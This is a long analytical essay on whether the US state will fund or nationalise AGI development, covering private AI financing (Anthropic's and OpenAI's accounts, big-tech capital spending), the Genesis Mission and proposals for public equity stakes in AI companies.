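The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI, capitalism and geopolitics, replied the same day that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". The evidence matters because a US crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. Each government would then see the other's spending as proof that it had been right to start, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

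In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, that gives some evidence of Chinese ambition. The memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI, and says the United States has no national programme with that name. But the institutes' ambition doesn't establish that China has a crash programme. Showing that would require evidence of budgets and chips on the scale that Levin and Maas describe.

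The memo's plan is more modest than the Commission's and in some ways more specific. It proposes several AGI projects in parallel, arguing that the country can afford more than one because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". One would put a computing cluster under a general on a military base near Washington, where the memo predicts faster permits and construction. A national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans and guarantees and buy shares, to attract private capital and reduce the demand on limited federal funds.

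This is hard to reconcile with the runway argument. Levin and Maas expect a state to step in because no one else could afford the final project, while the Special Competitive Studies Project thinks the state can run several projects cheaply and get private investors to share the cost of infrastructure. If it is right about the price, a shortage of private money is a poor reason for the programme, and the remaining reasons are coordination, speed and the government's own access to the result. The memo leaves "The Nationalization Issue" open and calls only for the government to clarify its role and that of companies.

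Neither proposal was binding. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that Congress often doesn't act on recommendations from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, although it thought the incoming Trump administration might take up some of those on trade. A year later, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) included a national goal for quantum computing by 2030 and a plan to rent China access to some advanced chips instead of selling them. It also proposed a government-owned drone factory run by a contractor. The Commission is evidently willing to recommend state ownership, but it didn't do so in its AGI recommendation. Its 2025 recommendation on advanced technology competition with China is classified.

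### Control without a takeover

Some researchers forecast "soft nationalisation" instead. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argued in 2024 that the US government would probably use a mix of policies to increase its control over AI companies without owning them.

Governments may regulate frontier AI companies rather than take them over, partly because rules and inspections cost far less. Buying a company, or seizing it and paying compensation, would require an enormous sum, and the government would risk lawsuits and the departure of the researchers it wanted. Regulation might also give a government most of what it wants if it worries mainly about misuse and theft.

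Aschenbrenner objects that ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and someone must decide, on unclear evidence, whether to delay a training run while a rival catches up. Rules written in advance might not help much with such decisions, and they would do little to make competing companies pool their researchers. Soft control therefore looks adequate if AI develops gradually, but much less so if progress suddenly speeds up. The two forecasts differ largely over how fast AI will improve, not over what governments can afford.

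Some events in 2026 fit soft nationalisation, including the restriction on Fable 5 and the voluntary testing of models before release. The chip industry also came under informal pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump directly lobbied Nvidia's board before it reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November, 11 days after he had resigned.

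These events don't show that the state is moving toward control of AI development. A temporary restriction can lapse, companies can leave a voluntary scheme, and presidents have long pressured company boards. The forecast would have stronger support if the government gained a standing legal power to approve each frontier model or to decide who could work on it.

### How the forecasts looked in December 2026

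Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and this prediction was fairly accurate. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the leaders of the main frontier companies were themselves warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation and a slowdown. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

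He also expected fear to make officials ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. So far it has mostly led legislators to look for ways to restrain the companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected bills in the new Congress on data centres, workers, chip exports and compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, and some politicians want mandatory "kill switches" or a ban on superintelligence. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. A politician would therefore struggle to win votes by promising to go faster, though a government could still start a secret or defensive programme.

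Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Such restrictions could slow a programme that needs to build at record speed, which makes the idea of using a military base easier to understand. A base would not remove the wider objections, though, because a large cluster would still draw on the region's electricity.

Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spying in the AI laboratories might trigger the takeover. In late October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties responded by pushing for investigations and tighter export controls. Legislators turned first to tools they already had, but this is only a partial test of Aschenbrenner's idea,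 because the scandal involved a chipmaker and nobody had reported the theft of a frontier model's weights.

A national programme would also need money from a divided government. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, while Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, remained president. Baird judged in October that Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role, and by 1 December it was still unclear what the new majority would do about AI. The president can use some existing powers without a new vote in Congress, but spending "trillions" on chips and electricity would require one. That makes gradual control easier than a large public project, at least in the short term.

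Even the idea of public ownership had a different purpose by then. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses government stakes mainly as a possible way for the country to share the wealth AI produces. A government that takes shares for that reason assumes the companies will succeed.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, since his range runs to 2028. He expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb before December 1941. If the leading laboratories merged under a defence contract, or their core researchers were moved to a secure site, that would be strong evidence that he was right. Levin and Maas set no date, so their argument is harder to test. They suggest watching for sudden, unexplained government spending on partnerships with AI companies, or a sharply nationalistic turn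 in a government's AI research policy.

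## Can private capital pay for AGI without the state?

So far, private capital has been able to pay for AGI development without the state. In their runway argument, Levin and Maas assume that the last stage of development will cost more than companies can raise, and they put the cost of a crash programme at about 0.4% of GDP. The largest technology companies now spend several times that share every year on data centres and chips. It is less certain that they can keep doing so, because in 2026 their spending overtook the cash their businesses bring in.

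### What the largest companies spend

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta about $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). These plans total about $745 billion. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

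Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Alphabet's chief financial officer told analysts in October that the company's capital expenditure would increase significantly, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate. SpaceX, which also builds frontier models, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, but it doesn't have that money yet. Its stock-market debut in June raised less than a third of that amount, $85.7 billion according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

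### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Alphabet and Amazon can fund AI from advertising and retail income. Anthropic and OpenAI have only AI sales and investors' money, so their accounts are a better test of whether AI can pay for itself. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish them in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about its accounts and investor presentations.

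| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | just over $8 billion | about $21 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Computing commitments or plans | nearly $900 billion | $856 billion |

Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025, including $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $9.7 billion in total expenses was therefore too low. Anthropic's sales have since grown much faster than its costs. By the end of October, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

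The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which is mostly an accounting effect. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The company lost $693 million on its operations in those six months and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

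OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports a total loss of about $38.5 billion that year, which must include items beyond running costs. Figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) suggest that OpenAI still spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it forecasts revenue of $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

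OpenAI and Anthropic plan to buy far more computing than their current sales can pay for. OpenAI told investors in February that its computing would cost about $600 billion, and raised the figure to $856 billion by July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Totals for Anthropic vary because journalists have counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft, with MarketWatch's $807 billion, which includes spending that may never happen. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the Reuters sum even if it doesn't use the capacity.

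Anthropic's IPO on 18 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion from the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest stock-market debut on record. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about $79.4 billion goes to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. A separate private placement of $26 billion would bring the total to $107.3 billion. Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* describes the placement as conditional and says the buyers are seven industrial partners.

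### The comparison with 0.4% of GDP

At today's US GDP of roughly $31 trillion, 0.4% comes to about $124 billion a year.

| | Amount | Multiple of $124 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, 2026 plans | $745 billion | 6.0 |
| Bank of America's high estimate for the largest cloud companies, 2027 | $1,163 billion | 9.4 |
| SpaceX's data-centre plans, 2027 | $278 billion | 2.2 |
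| Anthropic's share sale and placement (one-off) | $107.3 billion | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, at the pace of early 2026 | $11.9 billion | 0.1 |

The private sector can now afford a programme of this size, which seemed beyond its means in 2020. Amazon's planned spending alone would pay for one with almost $100 billion left over. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had enough cash in June to fund one for a full year.

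The sums for frontier development itself are much smaller, as the table's last row shows. Anthropic's research computing would have to grow about tenfold to match a programme of 0.4% of GDP. Companies could afford a Manhattan Project for AGI, but these figures don't show that any of them is running one.

### What the comparison hides

Much of the capital expenditure has little to do with AGI. The companies don't consistently report AI spending separately, so the published figures cover everything they build, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example. According to a headline in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026), 85% of the large cloud companies' cloud revenue comes from outside AI. Executives say AI demand accounts for most of the new data-centre spending, so the 85% figure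 can't be applied to the new buildings. But a large part of that demand comes from people using existing models.

If a sixth of the four companies' $745 billion went to developing frontier AI, it would match 0.4% of GDP, so only a smaller share would change the result. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real share is above or below a sixth.

Anthropic's accounts give the best available breakdown of a single developer's computing spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the $5.93 billion was for training. Its staff also use Claude for ordinary office work,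 so the figure may overstate what it spends on new models.

Some of the money can also be counted twice. When Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the payment helps cover data centres already included in Amazon's capital expenditure. Suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which all supply Anthropic with chips or computing, were among the buyers in the November placement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. A supplier that invests in its customer is partly paying for its own sales, so the investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence in AI. Some of the capital is also not strictly private, since Gulf state funds are among the investors in frontier companies.

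The private total is also split among rivals who duplicate each other's work, so a merged national programme might get more research from $124 billion than they do.

### When would the cost outgrow private money?

A simple formula shows how long private money might last if costs keep growing. Let C be the yearly cost of a frontier effort now, g the factor by which it grows each year, and M the most that private investors would pay in a year. After t years the cost is C × gᵗ. Setting that equal to M and solving for t gives

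t = ln(M/C) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For C, we can use Anthropic's spending on research computing, which was $11.9 billion a year at the pace of the first half of 2026. It was at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, so half-year spending grew by a factor of up to 4.9. Other measures grew more slowly. Anthropic's total computing bill tripled between 2024 and 2025, and capital expenditure at the five largest cloud companies doubled in the first nine months of 2026. The table includes both of these slower rates and a hypothetical rate that is slower still.

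| Growth factor per year (g) | Years to reach $124 billion (0.4% of GDP) | Years to reach $745 billion (the four companies' 2026 capital expenditure) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 10.2 |

If growth continued at the fastest rate from spring 2026, one company's spending on research computing would exceed 0.4% of GDP in autumn 2027 and the four companies' current capital expenditure in late 2028. At a growth factor of 1.5, it would not reach that expenditure until 2036.

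The answer depends much more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. If investors would pay twice as much as assumed, the date comes only about five months later at a growth factor of 4.9, or one year later at a factor of 2. An error in C has an equally small effect. If another company's research already costs twice as much as Anthropic's, its date comes about five months or one year earlier.

Growth by a factor of 4.9 probably can't last. Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter were about $5 billion, not much above its quarterly average of $4.5 billion in the first half. But its contracts suggest more growth. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, nearly six times its present bill. If spending took three years to reach that level, it would grow by a factor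 of 1.8 a year.

The formula also treats the ceiling as fixed, although investors will pay more if revenue rises. Suppose the ceiling itself grows by a factor h each year. The formula becomes

t = ln(M/C) / ln(g/h)

If the higher ceiling rose 1.5-fold each year (h = 1.5), close to the rise from the 2026 plans to Bank of America's estimate for 2027, costs growing 4.9-fold a year would reach it after 3.5 years, compared with 2.6 if the ceiling stayed fixed. Costs that doubled each year would reach it after 14 years instead of 6. Costs that grew no faster than the ceiling would never reach it.

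The runway argument therefore requires the cost of frontier research to keep growing much faster than investors' willingness to pay until AGI arrives. Nobody knows what AGI will cost, so it could cost less than the ceiling on private funding or far more. A company that reached the ceiling could also continue more slowly, since it could keep spending at the same level. Developers may also slow down for safety reasons, which would lower g.

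### How private finance could fail

The companies' need for outside money has grown quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure and generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations. Murugaboopathy (2026) found in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that this was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. The companies have cut share buybacks by 83% to save cash. Amazon's third-quarter capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by almost 80%, and the company took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

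The five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds between January and September. Google, Microsoft and Meta have also signed about $900 billion of contracts for data centres, servers and other infrastructure that have not yet begun and don't yet count as debt, according to The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026). Lenders may tolerate this from Microsoft for a long time, but Oracle has much less room to borrow. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P Global has downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk, the grade at which many funds may no longer hold a company's bonds.

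Debt is riskier when it pays for chips, which may be worth little before their owner has repaid the loan. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) cites a GlobalData analyst who warns that companies will struggle to refinance debt if demand slows or chips become obsolete sooner than expected. Depreciation, the loss in value that companies record for their equipment, reached $44.5 billion at the four largest of these companies in the second quarter of 2026, up 24% from a year earlier.

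A failure could also spread along the supply chain. Lenders and chipmakers finance much of Anthropic's equipment through separate companies. The first of these deals, Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers can't get financing, or must pay more for it, the capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. A developer with plenty of customers could therefore still run short of computing if its suppliers' lenders lost confidence.

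Anthropic's margin for error is fairly thin. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing. If that ratio holds, it will need revenue of almost $190 billion a year to pay for its five largest deals, well over twice the rate it reached in October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing for tenfold yearly growth and got only fivefold, or if the growth came a year late.

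Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was set to lose more than $2 trillion in market value in October. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported results, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances.

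### OpenAI and the federal backstop

If lenders lose confidence, a company may ask the state to guarantee its debts before anyone proposes that the state fund the work directly. OpenAI seemed to ask for such a guarantee in November 2025, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". A guarantee would have made borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same chips.

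Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had muddied the point. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees to build US chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

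The episode is weak evidence that AGI needs state money, because almost any company would like a guarantee that lowers its interest rate, even if it could borrow without one. OpenAI has also kept finding private investors. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The episode does show that guarantees come up readily when a company has promised to buy more than it can afford, and that the idea was very unpopular politically in 2025. A government might be more willing to offer one if a large developer were about to collapse.

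### If the markets reject the companies

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think the state should be ready for such a collapse. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay that Schneier posted on his site in August 2026, argue as follows:

1. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear.
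2. The best models perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind them, so prices stay low.
3. Investors may therefore conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic can't earn an adequate return, and the companies would then collapse.
4. Their products and staff would still be valuable to the public.
5. So the government should take the companies over and run them as public agencies.

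They would split each company in two. The research arm would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Investors and executives would get no large exit payouts, and salaries would follow civil-service scales.

The second step has some support. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because AI costs were exceeding their budgets. Schneier and Sanders also doubt that serving customers can ever be profitable, even excluding training costs. Anthropic's prospectus, published two months after the essay, is evidence against that. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers,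 or 66 cents after also subtracting partners' fees and marketing. Its losses come mainly from research on future models. OpenAI might have much worse margins, and Anthropic's could shrink as competitors cut prices.

Private AI could survive the failure of two companies, contrary to the third step. Google, Meta or Microsoft could buy a bankrupt developer's models and hire its researchers, probably at a low price. The state would have a stronger reason to intervene if investors lost faith in every AI company at once, but the government would then have to ask whether the investors were right.

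The rescue would not necessarily pay for AGI either. Schneier and Sanders call replacing humans with AGI a "fanciful and anti-social goal" and want the public laboratories to make AI useful instead. They would also limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. Under their plan, state money would keep existing products available while the race to AGI slowed or ended.

A government that wanted to finish AGI would face the same costs that investors had failed to cover. Schneier and Sanders put the US government's whole research and development portfolio at $200 billion. That is less than Amazon plans to spend on capital expenditure in 2026, and a little over a quarter of the total for the four companies. Congress could raise the money, because it can tax and borrow on a scale that no company can match, but it would have to do so just after a crash had made AI look like a bad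 investment.

### Are investors still willing to pay?

Anthropic's share sale was the largest single test in 2026 of whether private capital can pay for AGI without the state. Shares in chip and cloud companies had been falling for weeks and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, but investors still asked for several times the number of shares on offer (AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026). Anthropic sold about 19% more shares than it had planned, at a price above its suggested range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17% above the sale price on their first day of trading, while US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

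Other companies were still raising large sums. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Buyers had some reason for optimism, since cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon had risen 38% in a year to $126 billion in the second quarter.

Investors may have been choosing among AI companies rather than putting more money into all of them. The economist Mohamed El-Erian thought they had sold other shares to free up money for Anthropic's, which would help explain why shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google fell that day. He compared the effect to a bond market in which large new borrowers push up interest rates for everyone. If he is right, each further share sale of this size will be harder, and investors will fund one developer partly by selling shares in the companies that build its data centres.

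Anthropic can wait longer than most before it needs to raise more money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed, still held $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. OpenAI will need more patience from investors. It hopes to go public in 2027, when it expects to burn $40 billion in cash, and its operating losses still exceed its revenue.

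## What has the US government paid for, and what has it only proposed?

The US government has paid for scientists to use AI and bought shares in the chipmaker Intel, but it has announced no programme that pays a frontier company to build AGI. Its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, receives computing and model access from AI companies. Most proposals for public ownership of those companies would not bring them money either.

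### What the Genesis Mission builds

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright also invoked the Apollo program in the Department of Energy's launch statement.

The core of the programme is the American Science and Security Platform, through which the Department of Energy connects researchers with federal data, supercomputers and AI tools. In a typical project, the Department of Veterans Affairs provides health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, and the Department of Energy provides supercomputers. Researchers use both to train models that detect disease earlier, so that veterans can get preventive care.

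A White House release on EIN Presswire, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), lists similar plans for other fields. Researchers will look for the causes of chronic disease and childhood cancer, and for new uses for existing drugs. They will also build "digital twins" (detailed computer simulations) of the electricity grid, buildings and transport infrastructure.

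According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, the energy under secretary who directs the programme, has the broader goal of doubling the productivity and impact of US research and development spending within a decade. He puts that spending at $1 trillion a year. It will be hard to tell whether he has succeeded, because the answer could depend on whether one counts papers, patents or new drugs. Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to define success by a single achievement. In this respect Genesis resembles the energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis, which also had several aims, more than it resembles the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

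### How much money is behind it

The executive order did not set a budget, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted. The White House announced the first large figure on 22 July 2026, with more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the programme had selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications.

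On 8 October the government added 12 projects in the programme's second phase and six in its first, bringing the first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day, the administration launched a wider set of science initiatives at a summit called "Science: A New Golden Age". The White House's fact sheet is titled *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), but an announcement can't show whether the initiatives will live up to that description.

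Dividing the $5 billion among the 278 projects gives $18 million each, but the average award is probably much smaller because the agencies are also contributing datasets, research facilities and future funding opportunities.

An agency's commitment also differs from money Congress has approved for the programme. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, and both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In late November the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding that expires on 11 December.

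Genesis is far smaller than the Manhattan Project was at its peak, when it took a share of GDP equal to about $124 billion a year today. If the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, that would be 4% of the Manhattan Project figure, and the Senate's ceiling for the Department of Energy is 0.4% of it. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the programme's impact, and he called Congress his highest priority. He has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

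Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other help. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. This sum is hard to compare with a cash grant, because giving a scientist access to an existing model may cost a company much less than it charges customers.

### Does any of this pay for AGI?

Very little of the announced work aims to build AGI. Most of it applies AI to a particular scientific or practical problem. Some projects will train foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, but these are for specific subjects such as new building materials. A model that predicts how concrete ages could be extremely useful without being able to write a contract or plan a business.

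The Department of Energy's October release says its new projects will advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but the word "superintelligence" in a federal budget is poor evidence that the money pays for AI much smarter than people. The administration now uses the term for much ordinary AI. For example, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* used "AI" in the programme's name. By November the Commerce Department was calling it the American SI Exports Program, although it still promoted chips, data tools and existing models.

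One can still reasonably argue that Genesis contributes to AGI. An AI system that could do original research in every field would meet most definitions of AGI, and Gil wants the project teams to show new ways of working that speed up discovery. Companies that give national laboratories access to their models may also learn from expert users where those models fail, and may gain paying customers whose fees would help finance the next model.

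These benefits are indirect, and nobody has shown that they are large. A programme to build AGI would need to pay for general models, the experiments behind them and the computing to train them. In early 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on research computing at an annual rate of $11.9 billion, more than twice the total Genesis commitment. If Congress cancelled Genesis, the frontier companies would lose a partner and some possible customers, but they could keep training their models.

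National laboratories, universities and companies apply for funding as teams. The teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. These terms are common in public research and give the government much less control than it had over the atomic bomb.

### The Intel stake

The US government bought part of Intel in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or about $20.50 each, according to Trend's *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia*. Intel called the holding passive because it came with no management rights.

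Intel issued the shares in exchange for federal grants. If it would have received the grants anyway, it gave up equity for no extra money. Intel also warned that the deal could make future grants harder to get.

The purchase supports the American chip industry, which isn't the same as paying for AGI. It could help AI developers if they bought Intel's chips or hired Intel to make their own, but Intel has many other customers.

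Soon after the Intel deal, people asked whether the government would also take a stake in Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government wasn't considering it because he didn't think Nvidia needed financial support. He mentioned shipbuilding as a more likely candidate and said the country had to be self-sufficient in critical industries. By Bessent's reasoning, the government would also have little reason to buy shares in Anthropic today, since the company has just raised more than $80 billion from investors.

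### Shares without payment

Later proposals assume instead that AI companies will become so valuable that the public should own part of them. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that each leading developer give 5% of its equity to public funds. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill for a 50% tax payable in shares. According to CoinGape, Trump has said the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but that could mean buying shares or receiving them free.

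The difference matters a great deal to the company. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has one billion shares, each worth $1,000. The state could acquire 5% of it in several ways:

| How the state gets 5% | What the state pays | New cash for the company | Value of each share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It buys new shares from the company | $52.6 billion | $52.6 billion | $1,000 |
| It buys existing shares from investors | $50 billion | None | $1,000 |
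| The company gives it new shares, or pays a tax with them | Nothing | None | $950 |

In the first and third cases, the company creates about 52.6 million new shares, giving the state 5% of the larger total. Only the first case finances development. When the state pays nothing, the company has the same cash, staff and computers as before, and existing shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares now represents a smaller part of the company.

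At November 2026 valuations, Altman's proposed 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion at Anthropic and $62.5 billion at OpenAI. Together, the two stakes would be worth about 15 times what the government paid for its Intel shares, but neither developer would receive any money to spend on research. If the government instead bought enough new shares from Anthropic to hold 5%, it would pay the company about $79 billion. That would be state financing, and almost as much as Anthropic raised in its record stock-market debut.

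A 50% tax on a company's stock would have a much larger effect. The developer in the example would have to issue another billion shares to the state, and the value of each existing share would fall to $500. The company would pay in shares, so it would not have to cut research to find cash, but it might struggle to raise money later. If investors thought there was a one-in-five chance of such a tax, they would pay about 10% less for new shares, and the company would have to sell 11% more of them to raise the same sum.

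If a tax, or the fear of another one, drove private investors away, AI companies might have to ask the state for money, which would frustrate people who want the public to own AI without paying for it. A small gift of shares is less likely to drive investors away, especially if the government credibly promises not to demand more. Companies may also prefer to give up 5% voluntarily if they think the alternative is a compulsory 50%.

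### Arguments for and against public stakes

Supporters of a public fund mainly want the country to share the wealth that AI produces, and the Congressional Research Service also concentrates on this purpose. The case is strongest if AGI replaces a lot of paid work, because income would then move from workers to the owners of AI companies. Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. A public fund would hold some of the shares that were gaining value.

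The public also has some claim to a return on earlier spending. In the White House's July release, Brian Stone, acting director of the National Science Foundation, said the agency had sustained AI research for decades. Taxpayers took some of the early risk through public grants, but the grants didn't give them shares in the companies that later used the results. A critic could answer that public science normally works this way, and that the public benefits from the companies' products and taxes.

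An ordinary tax on profits could share the gains without making the state an owner, but it would raise little from companies that aren't yet profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic both had operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Shares give the public a claim on expected future profits, but the government can spend that wealth only when it sells the shares or receives dividends, and their value can fall before then. The government's Intel stake lost about a third of its peak value in this autumn's selloff.

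David Sacks objected to a federal bailout on the grounds that other frontier companies would replace one that failed. The same objection applies to buying shares in a struggling developer. If he is right, a government that buys shares to keep a developer alive is spending public money to protect that developer's investors. The objection is much weaker when a company gives the government shares, because taxpayers don't put any money at risk.

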